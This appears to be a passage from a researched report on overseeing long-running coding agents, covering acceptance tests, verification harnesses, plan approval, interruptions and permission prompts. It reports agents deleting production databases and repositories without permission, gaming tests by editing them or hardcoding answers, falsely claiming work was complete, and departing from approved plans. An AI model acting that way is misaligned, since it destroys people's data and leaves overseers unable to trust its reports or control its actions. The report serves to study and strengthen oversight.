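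To reverse the switch properly, someone has to copy the new charges back, refund the wrong ones and write to the customers. Even after a refund, the customer has already received the invoice and may have entered it in their own accounts. If the agent had deleted the old database at hour 16 as planned, with no backup, the restored code would have no data to read. Such steps are a small share of what coding agents do, but reverting to an earlier commit does not undo them.

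PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the coding tool Cursor, running that model, was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system meant for testing, when its credentials didn't match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, without asking anyone. The deletion took nine seconds, and the resulting crisis lasted 30 hours.

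TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that the live data and the backups were on the same volume. Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion command without asking for confirmation. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that the agent had found a long-lived access token on disk and that the interface treated its request like one from any deployment script. People who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the interface had no such grace period.

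Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). PocketOS could not do so itself and had already begun to rebuild its records by hand. The case is a warning for the billing engineer, whose agent spends most of the job on test copies, because PocketOS's agent was also working in staging when a forgotten token gave it access to systems outside it.

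Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface (Railway, 2026). The delay leaves time to undo a deletion, but a person still has to notice the loss before it ends. It will help a company whose service stops working, since its customers will complain within minutes. It would help less with the old billing database, because nothing would seem wrong until the finance department next needed its tax reports, perhaps weeks after the deletion had become permanent.

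Backups don't always recover everything either. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and the backups saved only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Railway instead requires human action before one kind of deletion. Its command for deleting files from a volume won't run for an AI agent, so a person has to run it.

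## Acceptance tests: deciding when the work is done

At hour 13 of the billing move, the agent tries to report that it has finished, and the harness makes it run the acceptance test first. If the agent passes, the engineer still needs to know how closely the test matches what the company wants, and whether the agent could have passed without doing the job.

### From a requirement to a test

No program can check the requirement "Move the billing service without disturbing customers." To turn it into a test, someone has to choose a starting state, an action and the correct result to expect. Programmers call the source of the correct result the oracle. The billing move has a good oracle because the old system can still produce invoices for comparison. A new feature has no earlier version to compare against, so a person usually has to decide what the correct result is.

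The engineer set this test at hour 1:

> Test A calculates each customer's balance from the old database and from the new one. The move passes if every pair matches to the cent.

An agent could pass Test A with a database that stores one copied balance per customer and none of the invoices behind it. The test also never runs the new billing code, which might charge every customer twice next month. A test that captures the goal has to make the new system do the old one's work:

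> Test B runs November's billing through test copies of both systems, each set to 31 October. The move passes if every invoice has the same recipient, address, currency, tax and total, if the new run finishes within four hours, if no customer pays twice when the run stops halfway and restarts, and if the finance department's tax report shows the same figures as before.

Test B would catch the doubled tax on foreign invoices, which the engineer otherwise discovers three hours after the switch. It takes longer to write, because the engineer has to ask the finance department what it uses the database for. It would also miss some faults, such as one in the year-end closing, which wouldn't show up in November.

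A useful test fails before the work starts. Alibaba's Qwen Team builds tests from real code changes and keeps only those that fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code (*The Verification Horizon*, 2026). The agent can run the test any number of times while it works, and the harness runs it again at the completion gate. If the test fails there, the harness sends the agent back to work with the error message. If it keeps failing, the harness should stop the run and call the engineer.

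Many developers require tests but let the agent write them. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) cites three well-known programmers who tell their agents to test the work at the end, and a fourth who uses agents to write code but finds their tests lacking. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a more careful arrangement, in which a model proposes an input and the expected output, a person confirms or corrects it, and the answer helps to choose between candidate programs. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) points out that nobody has settled whether to ask people about every test or only the doubtful ones.

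Agents write a lot of tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude Code typically wrote more than seven times as many as people did. Researchers can measure a test suite's quality by planting small faults in a program and counting how many the suite catches. By this measure the agents' suites were better than the human ones, but their advantage shrank as projects grew, and on large projects OpenAI's Codex only matched the human suites.

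It is less clear that these tests help the agent finish its own work. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote new test files in 97.6 per cent of its attempts and solved 63.4 per cent of the issues, while GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4 per cent and solved 71.8 per cent. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged test writing did not significantly change the number of issues solved. The test files also contained more statements that print a value than statements that check it against an expected one, so the agents seem to have used them largely to look at what the program was doing, which doesn't establish whether the work is done.

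### Seventeen ways to make an agent check its work

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of adding checks to a harness. They tested each with seven models from Chinese developers on 31 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per task. Without the added checks, the models solved an average of 55.1 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9 per cent of the SWE-bench issues. The table gives the range of average gains in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of the cost without the checks.

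| Type of check | What the harness does | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (2 designs) | Asks the agent at the start to verify its work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders (3) | Repeats the request during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Completion gates (8) | Sends the agent back to check when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 for gates that reject the work |
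| Separate critic (4) | Has another model examine the work and report faults | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

The completion gates in this study relied on the agent to check its own work, with no acceptance test. The strongest gate nearly matched the critic on SWE-bench Verified, but it cost about 50% more than having no gate. In most runs where the harness rejected the work, the agent then changed files, whether or not it had found the real fault.

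The critic was an automated reviewer running on a cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus. It started with an empty context window, received the task and the agent's changes, and could run its own checks in the agent's workspace without editing the work. In one task, the agent, MiniMax-M2.5, wrote a search pattern for dates in a log, tested it, and declared the job finished. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent's tests had contained the same wrong assumption as its code.

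In two of the four critic designs, the critic also saw the full record of the agent's run, which raised the critic's cost by 29 to 43 per cent without consistently improving the results. Using more critics did help on Terminal-Bench, where four raised the success rate from 62.7 to 65.8 per cent but increased the total cost by a third.

Some models scored lower with added checks. DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 10.7 points on Terminal-Bench with a gate that required it to run and check its work, and DeepSeek V4-Pro lost 9.2 points on SWE-bench Verified with one that required it to inspect its changes. Kimi K2.7 Code lost 8.3 points on Terminal-Bench when the user's message included the instruction to verify. Even with a critic, DeepSeek V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 each lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Verified under one of the four designs. Each model made fewer than 100 attempts per design on each benchmark,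 so a single attempt changes its score by about a point and the smaller losses may be chance.

Checking can also damage the work. In one task, agents had to publish files from several branches of a repository. Qwen3.7-Max, following an instruction to verify its work, deleted the repository to prepare another test and lost part of the setup. Kimi K2.7 Code responded to a gate by pushing test content to the published branches and left it there. Both models passed the task without the added check. A billing agent that ran similar tests on a live service might send test invoices to real customers.

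No person reviewed work during these runs. People had written the tests behind the SWE-bench scores. On a third benchmark of 18 visual tasks, raters compared the finished results and also preferred the work a critic had reviewed. The gains are therefore evidence that checkpoints extend autonomy. Zhang and colleagues didn't test what an engineer in the critic's place would have caught.

### Contracts that a model writes for itself

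A critic needs something to check the work against, and on a long job much of what counts as done stays implicit. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, describe a harness from August 2026 that writes the requirements out one subtask at a time:

1. A manager, which has no access to the files, reads a record of verified facts and writes a contract for the next subtask. The contract states the goal, the acceptance criteria and what the agent must leave alone.
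2. An executor does the subtask in an empty context window.
3. An auditor with read-only access compares the result with the contract.
4. The manager updates the record from the auditor's evidence. The executor's claim to have finished doesn't count.

With Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, the harness raised the share of tasks completed from 51.8 to 80.7 per cent on WeaveBench, which mixes command-line work with desktop programs, from 69.7 to 77.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and from 2.8 to 8.3 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop tasks. On 34 of the OSWorld tasks, it raised Claude Opus 4.7's share from about 20 to about 35 per cent. The harness used 2.3 times as many tokens as the plain agent on WeaveBench but 24 per cent fewer on Terminal-Bench. It did worse than the plain agent on a few kinds of short analytical task in Terminal-Bench.

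In one WeaveBench task, the agent had to use LibreOffice to standardise a document's headings. Without the contracts, it edited the underlying file directly, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored zero. With them, it used LibreOffice as required, and the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings in the file. The harness also changed how the agent planned and how much history it carried, so the comparison can't show how much the acceptance criteria contributed.

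No person wrote or approved the contracts. The manager can stop and ask for information or permission, but if it misreads the goal without noticing, the auditor will check the work against the wrong contract. Using the same model for every role makes such a misreading more likely to go unnoticed. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt banking, law and consulting tasks ten times each. Of the values on which all ten attempts agreed, 34 per cent were wrong. Having the model check such values against the source files and revise its answer improved on a single attempt by about six points on average.

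People can contribute before the run by writing the criteria. In Gupta and Chandwani (2026), *LH-Bench*, three models graded 92 attempts to turn designs into web pages. Their grades agreed more when experienced engineers had written the criteria (0.60) than when a model had (0.46), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### When the test becomes the target

*The Verification Horizon* describes every automatic check as "only a proxy for human intent". An agent trying to pass a check may do so without meeting that intent, by adding special cases for the test inputs, changing the test, or writing a weak one.

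In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents break their instructions to pass tests. They altered tests to contradict the written task and told the agents to stop and report any faulty test, so every pass meant that an agent had disobeyed. On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time when one expected value was wrong, and 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Newer models have replaced all of these.

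*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 systems to build, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, but not the tests that combined those features. Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with project size. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, though size explained only part of the variation.

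Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but most of it came from programs whose parts didn't work together, and deliberate exploits were rare. The most extreme case was a C compiler that had stored the answers to the visible tests. It scored 97 per cent on those and zero on the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that scored 53 per cent on the visible tests and 43 per cent on the hidden ones, but the harness selected for the visible score and so replaced it with the fake.

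A person who supervises the work may miss the same gap. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, by their account under continuous human supervision. It scored 97.8 per cent on the visible tests and 83.3 per cent on the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The well-known test suite used to develop it contained only valid programs.

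Tampering seems to be much rarer in ordinary work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 472 real performance fixes in which agents had changed tests, and only three removed any. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps of agent work and found no case where the agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed, though it did confirm 13 false claims that the work was complete. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, 2026) examined pull requests on a larger scale and found that agents added checks to the tests they modified more often than developers did, but the data couldn't show whether agents also weakened tests more often.

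The high rates come from tasks that an agent can't pass honestly, or can pass with less work by cheating. Desai and colleagues report that on the very long projects in SWE-Marathon, attempts to get round the tests occurred on 15 of the 20 tasks and used between 5 and 45 per cent of the tokens that honest work needed. A billing agent is therefore most likely to game its test when the test is wrong or the agent can't do the job, and in both cases the engineer would want to know about the problem rather than see a pass.

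### Work that passes but isn't fit to merge

An agent can pass a project's tests without cheating and still produce work that the maintainers would reject. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent could not see the maintainers' tests, and it passed them 38 per cent of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged none of them ready to merge. All four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, on tasks that had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours.

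METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. The adjustment was needed because the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

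Maintainers refused some of the changes over style and project standards. They refused others because the change broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem, even though the tests had passed. The result gives a rough measure of what a company would lose if it kept the tests and removed the reviewer. Developers who treat a passing test as proof already do much the same. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't meet the maintainers' standards.

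### Who should own the test

The most direct remedy is for people to write the tests. In *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025), agents had only to make the code pass tests that people had written, and they succeeded on 94.3 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. A manual check of 800 runs found seven cases of agents gaming the tests. The agents could see the tests, so the score isn't comparable with ordinary results, but it suggests that stating the goal precisely was the harder part of the job. Writing tests takes staff time, and the tests can also be flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from real pull requests can be too strict and fail correct solutions, because their writers wanted to validate one particular change.

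Zhong and colleagues measured what several other remedies cost and how well they worked:

| Remedy | Effect on honest work | Effect on gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests from the agent | Lower scores | Falls almost to zero |
| Let the agent read the tests but not change them | Scores recover | Stops edits, but special cases still work |
| Tell the agent firmly to stop at a faulty test | No significant change on short problems | GPT-5 falls from 92 to 1 per cent on short problems, but only from 66 to 54 on larger ones |
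| Let the agent hand the task to a person | Slightly lower scores | GPT-5 falls from 54 to 9 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.1 changes much less |

Models used to monitor the agent for gaming caught only 42 to 65 per cent of cases on the larger tasks. Giving the agent more tests is also unreliable. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database project but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

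The billing engineer can get most of the benefit of hidden tests without making the agent guess what they require. The agent may run Test B on October's data any number of times. At the completion gate, the harness runs the same test on November's invoices, which the agent has never seen, using a copy of the test that the agent can't edit. The agent can also write its own tests, but they don't count towards acceptance. The engineer needs a few hours to prepare this.

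The engineer also has to stay available to change the test. Suppose the old code has charged too little tax in one country for years. Correct new code will fail Test B, because the test treats the old invoices as correct. An agent that has to pass the test may copy the error, and an agent that can edit the test may leave that country out. The finance department needs to know in either case, since the company may owe back taxes. If the engineer writes Test B and then leaves the project, the test still helps the agent nearly as much, but nobody is there to decide that the test is wrong.

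## Plan approval, questions and interruptions: how people steer the work

By the acceptance test at hour 13, the agent has done most of the billing move. Correcting a misunderstanding earlier takes less work, and the engineer can do so when approving the plan, when answering the agent's questions, or by interrupting the agent.

At hour 1, the agent proposes a plan to switch the live service over on the 30th. The engineer rejects it because the finance department closes its books that day, and the agent moves the switch to the 2nd.

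At hour 5, the agent finds 312 old invoices that list no currency. It asks the engineer, who learns from the finance department that the invoices came from a Swiss firm the company bought in 2019 and are all in francs. The agent could not have learned this from the code or the database.

At hour 10, the engineer checks on the agent and sees it redesigning the invoice layout, which nobody had asked for. The engineer tells it to stop.

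Plan approval is the only human checkpoint that happens on every run, because the harness makes the agent wait for an answer. The agent asks about currencies only if it recognises that it lacks a fact, and the engineer interrupts only if they happen to look.

### Approving a plan before the work starts

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many users approve permission requests by reflex and examine plans more closely.

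Fatigue probably explains part of the difference, but the two rates would differ even if people read everything with equal care. Most permission requests concern harmless commands, such as running a test. A plan contains many decisions, and a user may dislike any of them. Someone who objected to 5 per cent of individual decisions would reject about 40 per cent of plans that contained ten.

Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't built anything yet. Many rejections are therefore probably requests for a change. The users who ask for a plan may be the ones who most want to review it.

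The rejection rate doesn't show whether people reject the right plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online, who supervised an agent on six simulated errands such as paying by credit card and booking a trip. About half could edit the agent's plan. Three of the plans had flaws, and most participants trusted them anyway. Editing helped with the worst plan, which combined two transactions in one step, so the agent carried out only one. The agent never completed that errand with the original plan, but it did so 10 to 13 per cent of the time when people could edit the plan. However, letting people edit made perfect plans slightly worse on average, and on one errand it cut the success rate from 95 to 75 per cent when the agent then worked alone. It also increased participants' mental load and frustration.

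These participants had no special knowledge of the errands, but the billing engineer knows the company, which is the main reason to show the engineer the plan. When 12 people tried Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that lets users edit an agent's plan and take over its browser, they usually edited plans to add their own preferences (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*).

Approval gives less control than it seems to, because the agent may not follow the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls this mismatch the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents had instructions to find a bug, reproduce it, fix it and validate the fix, or to follow a variation of that plan, but nothing enforced the instructions. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and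 other models left out steps or changed their order.

The standard plan still helped agents fix more bugs, and repeating it every five steps helped further. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with none, and even sensible extra steps could lower the success rate if they didn't fit how the model usually worked. *The Default Trap* (2026) also found that plans had limited benefits. They strongly changed which information some agents looked up first, but their effect on success ranged from a loss of 19 percentage points to a gain of 8. Researchers supplied the plans in both studies, so the results may differ when agents propose their own.

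The engineer who approves a switch scheduled for the 2nd has therefore given the agent an instruction, which it may forget or override by hour 15. If the date matters, the harness has to enforce it, for instance by blocking the agent's access to the live database until then.

### How much a little help adds

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI alone and with a simulated user in place of a person. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and reading files. The system answered 30.3 per cent correctly on its own and 51.9 per cent with the simulated user, although it asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. The simulated user was the same model as the agents, GPT-4o, but it had notes on how a person had solved each task.

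The 10 per cent figure understates the help, because the simulated user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer in the 18 per cent of tasks where the agent had none. If most of those answers were right, they would account for most of the gain. Its notes often contained the answer, though the researchers instructed it not to give the answer away. When a stronger model without notes played the user, the success rate was 42.6 per cent.

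The evidence from programming is cleaner. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which removed details such as error messages, and gave the full text to a simulated user. Agents that questioned this user solved up to 74 per cent more issues than agents that had to guess. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with the full issues. But the researchers had to order the agents to ask, because by default the agents went ahead without the missing details.

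*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) let newer models decide when to ask a person for missing or conflicting information. Each of the 300 tasks had three to five gaps, such as a missing threshold or two contradictory requirements, and the agent could ask a simulated person about them. Models solved 67 to 91 per cent of tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given all the information, but 1 to 39 per cent when they had to notice the gaps and ask. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 69.1 to 9.4 per cent.

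The design makes the fall steeper because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that finds each of four gaps 60 per cent of the time will find all four only 13 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained a smaller model by rewarding it for asking questions well, it asked better questions and completed more tasks.

One result from Trinh and colleagues, who didn't study plan approval, suggests that approving a plan can't replace later questions. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11 per cent when it had only the task description. Similarly, the billing agent couldn't have asked about the 312 invoices at hour 1, because it hadn't seen them yet.

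### When an answer comes too late

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how long an agent's question can wait. The researchers removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it after a fixed share of the actions the agent would normally need. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Missing information | Never supplied | After 90% of the work | After 50% | After 10% | Supplied from the start |
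|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool-use tasks: what to deliver | 40 | 39 | 44 | 78 | 80 |
| Short tool-use tasks: which data to use | 33 | 25 | 36 | 46 | 57 |
| Software repairs: what to deliver | 46 | 71 | 67 | 86 | 83 |
| Software repairs: which data to use | 63 | 75 | 79 | 100 | 83 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of the work, and that any answer in the second half is worse than none. Their results for short tasks roughly fit this, but in software repairs even an answer near the end was clearly better than no answer, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. Each software row covers fewer than 25 combinations of task and model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

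Until the switch at hour 15, the billing move is like the repairs, because the agent can still correct the Swiss invoices on its test copies.

Agents that could ask questions freely tended to ask them late or not at all. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 per cent of sessions, with the first coming 43 per cent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. But Sonnet succeeded in 11 per cent of sessions, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-5.2, so the number of questions is a poor guide to how useful they were.

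A long conversation can also make the work harder. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user began with incomplete instructions, revealed the rest in stages and criticised the code along the way. The strongest models solved about half as many tasks as when they received all the instructions at once. They forgot requirements and broke working code as the feedback accumulated. Yet developers often work like the simulated user. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went.

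In all these trials of questions and help, a model or a prepared message took the person's place. The trials are good evidence that missing information matters, but none of them needed a person to supply it. If the billing company had written down where the Swiss invoices came from, the agent could have read the note and the engineer would have added nothing at hour 5. In practice, nobody knew beforehand that the agent would need this information. The trials also didn't test whether anyone would refuse something harmful, so they support checkpoints more as a way to extend autonomy than as a means of control.

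### How people steer Claude Code in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes what people do on their own projects. It covers Claude Code sessions up to early 2026 and nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, Anthropic counted turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

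The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

Experienced users gave Claude more freedom but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking permission, in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude on 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so on about 9 per cent.

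Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
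| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Some of the interruptions are therefore not oversight, because a user who stops Claude for being slow hasn't necessarily found anything wrong with its work.

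Among the tool calls by customers' agents, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would include about eight that nobody could undo. About 73 per cent of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The figure was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for highly complex ones. Claude made these estimates too, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for involvement are probably lower.

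In *SWE-chat*, a study from outside Anthropic, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5 per cent. Anthropic had found that questions were more common than interruptions. The studies may count questions differently, and developers who publish their logs may not be typical.

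Baumann and colleagues also counted objections made after a turn ended. Users corrected Claude, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of turns, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. Most steering happened in these replies, which Anthropic's interruption rate excludes.

### What a fall in interventions means

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users are giving Claude more autonomy and getting better results.

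Better agents are probably part of the explanation, but the success rate covers only the hardest category of task, while the average number of interventions covers sessions of all kinds. Suppose a hard job needs eight interventions and a small errand needs two. If errands grow from half of all sessions to four-fifths, the average falls from 5 to 3.2, even though hard jobs need as much help as before.

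Software can also do some of the correcting. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects when a coding agent has gone wrong and steers it back. In a live comparison of sessions with and without the system, it cut engineers' interventions by 4.2 per cent. The engineers could still step in whenever they liked.

Inattention would also lower the count. If the billing engineer hadn't checked in at hour 10, the session would have had one fewer intervention but would have produced a redesigned invoice that nobody wanted. The doubled success rate suggests inattention wasn't the main cause at Anthropic, but Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could miss a problem that only an attentive user would notice.

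In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over half of its researchers' successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. These durations are estimates of how long a person would have taken. A classifier judged the outcomes, and the figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes.

OpenAI concluded that agents "still require significant human steering to be successful", and Fortune (2026) wrote that more than half of these tasks "still required" an intervention. The agents may have needed that help, but we can't tell from the share of tasks that included an intervention. If researchers intervened in a random 60 per cent of tasks and their messages had no effect, about 60 per cent of the successful tasks would still include an intervention. The engineer's message at hour 10 kept the company from getting a layout it didn't want, but the agent would have moved the database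 safely without it.

A company could use the commits it already has to better measure whether interventions help. When someone intervenes on a test copy, the company could run the agent twice from the last commit, once with the message and once without, and compare the results over many tasks. This would be more reliable than comparing tasks with and without interventions. People tend to step in when a task is going badly, so tasks with interventions may fail more often even if the help is valuable.

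### Whether experienced users still oversee the work

Anthropic argues that experienced users stop approving every action but still monitor the work and step in when something goes wrong, so they "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight". Its main evidence is the rising interruption rate, which does count against the idea that experienced users have stopped watching, because they would then interrupt less.

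However, auto-approval itself could cause some of the rise in interruptions. Suppose a new user reads 40 permission requests and refuses one. An experienced user turns the requests off and later has to interrupt the agent to stop a similar action. Interruptions have risen from zero to one, while the number of actions a person saw beforehand has fallen from 40 to zero.

The rate per turn can also mislead. If experienced users' turns are twice as long, interrupting 9 per cent of them means slightly fewer interruptions per hour of the agent's work than interrupting 5 per cent of the shorter ones. The two trends may also come from different people, with some approving everything without looking and others watching closely. Anthropic mentions two further explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and Claude Code's default settings push new users towards approving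 each action.

Users can object to half of what an agent does and still miss serious faults. Baumann and colleagues found that in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code, users objected about as often as in other sessions, but the code introduced 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code that people had written themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the users were careless. A better test of Anthropic's claim would be to plant faults in the work and compare how many of them new and experienced users stop in time.

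The change in oversight matters more when the agent can do harm quickly. While the billing agent works on test copies, the engineer can safely interrupt late. But an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Even an attentive engineer would be unlikely to read the command, understand it and interrupt in that time, so watching the agent can't replace the permission prompt at hour 16.

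## Permission prompts for single actions and the software that replaces them

When the billing agent asks to delete the old database at hour 16, it hasn't yet done anything irreversible. A permission prompt works in four steps:

1. The agent's model outputs a request to run a command.
2. The harness compares the request with its rules. It runs some commands at once, blocks others and holds the rest.
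3. If the harness holds the command, it shows it to the engineer and waits.
4. If the engineer allows the command, the harness runs it and gives the model the result. If the engineer refuses, the agent has to find another way or stop.

The engineer can therefore refuse in time but may not notice the problem. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks as the least informative kind. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

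### Sandboxes and allow-rules

An agent on a long job may take thousands of actions, and nobody could carefully approve each one. Harnesses use sandboxes and allow-rules to reduce the number of permission prompts.

A sandbox limits which files an agent can change and whether it can reach the network. The agent needs no approval to act within those limits. By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit within one folder and run commands without network access, and it has to ask before going further.

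An allow-rule lets a certain kind of command run without a prompt. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rules for commands that only display pull requests or inspect running services. OpenAI's administrators can also set limits that employees can't override. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read project files freely but has to ask before most edits, shell commands and network requests (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). Some prompts offer "Yes, and don't ask again", which turns a single answer into an allow-rule (Anthropic, *Configure permissions*).

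Users often loosen these limits. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 5 per cent of people using Claude Code from the command line had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent had rules with much the same effect, such as one allowing every command that starts with `python`, since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts.

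OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues mention one employee whose settings always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

Loose permission settings can contribute to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the prompts told the user too little.

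### Approval fatigue

Many users loosen the rules because of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to them. Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97 per cent according to the company's August figures. These rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous.

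*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a survey of 107 software practitioners on how they handle prompts. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so people may still be alert to some risky commands after they stop reading routine ones.

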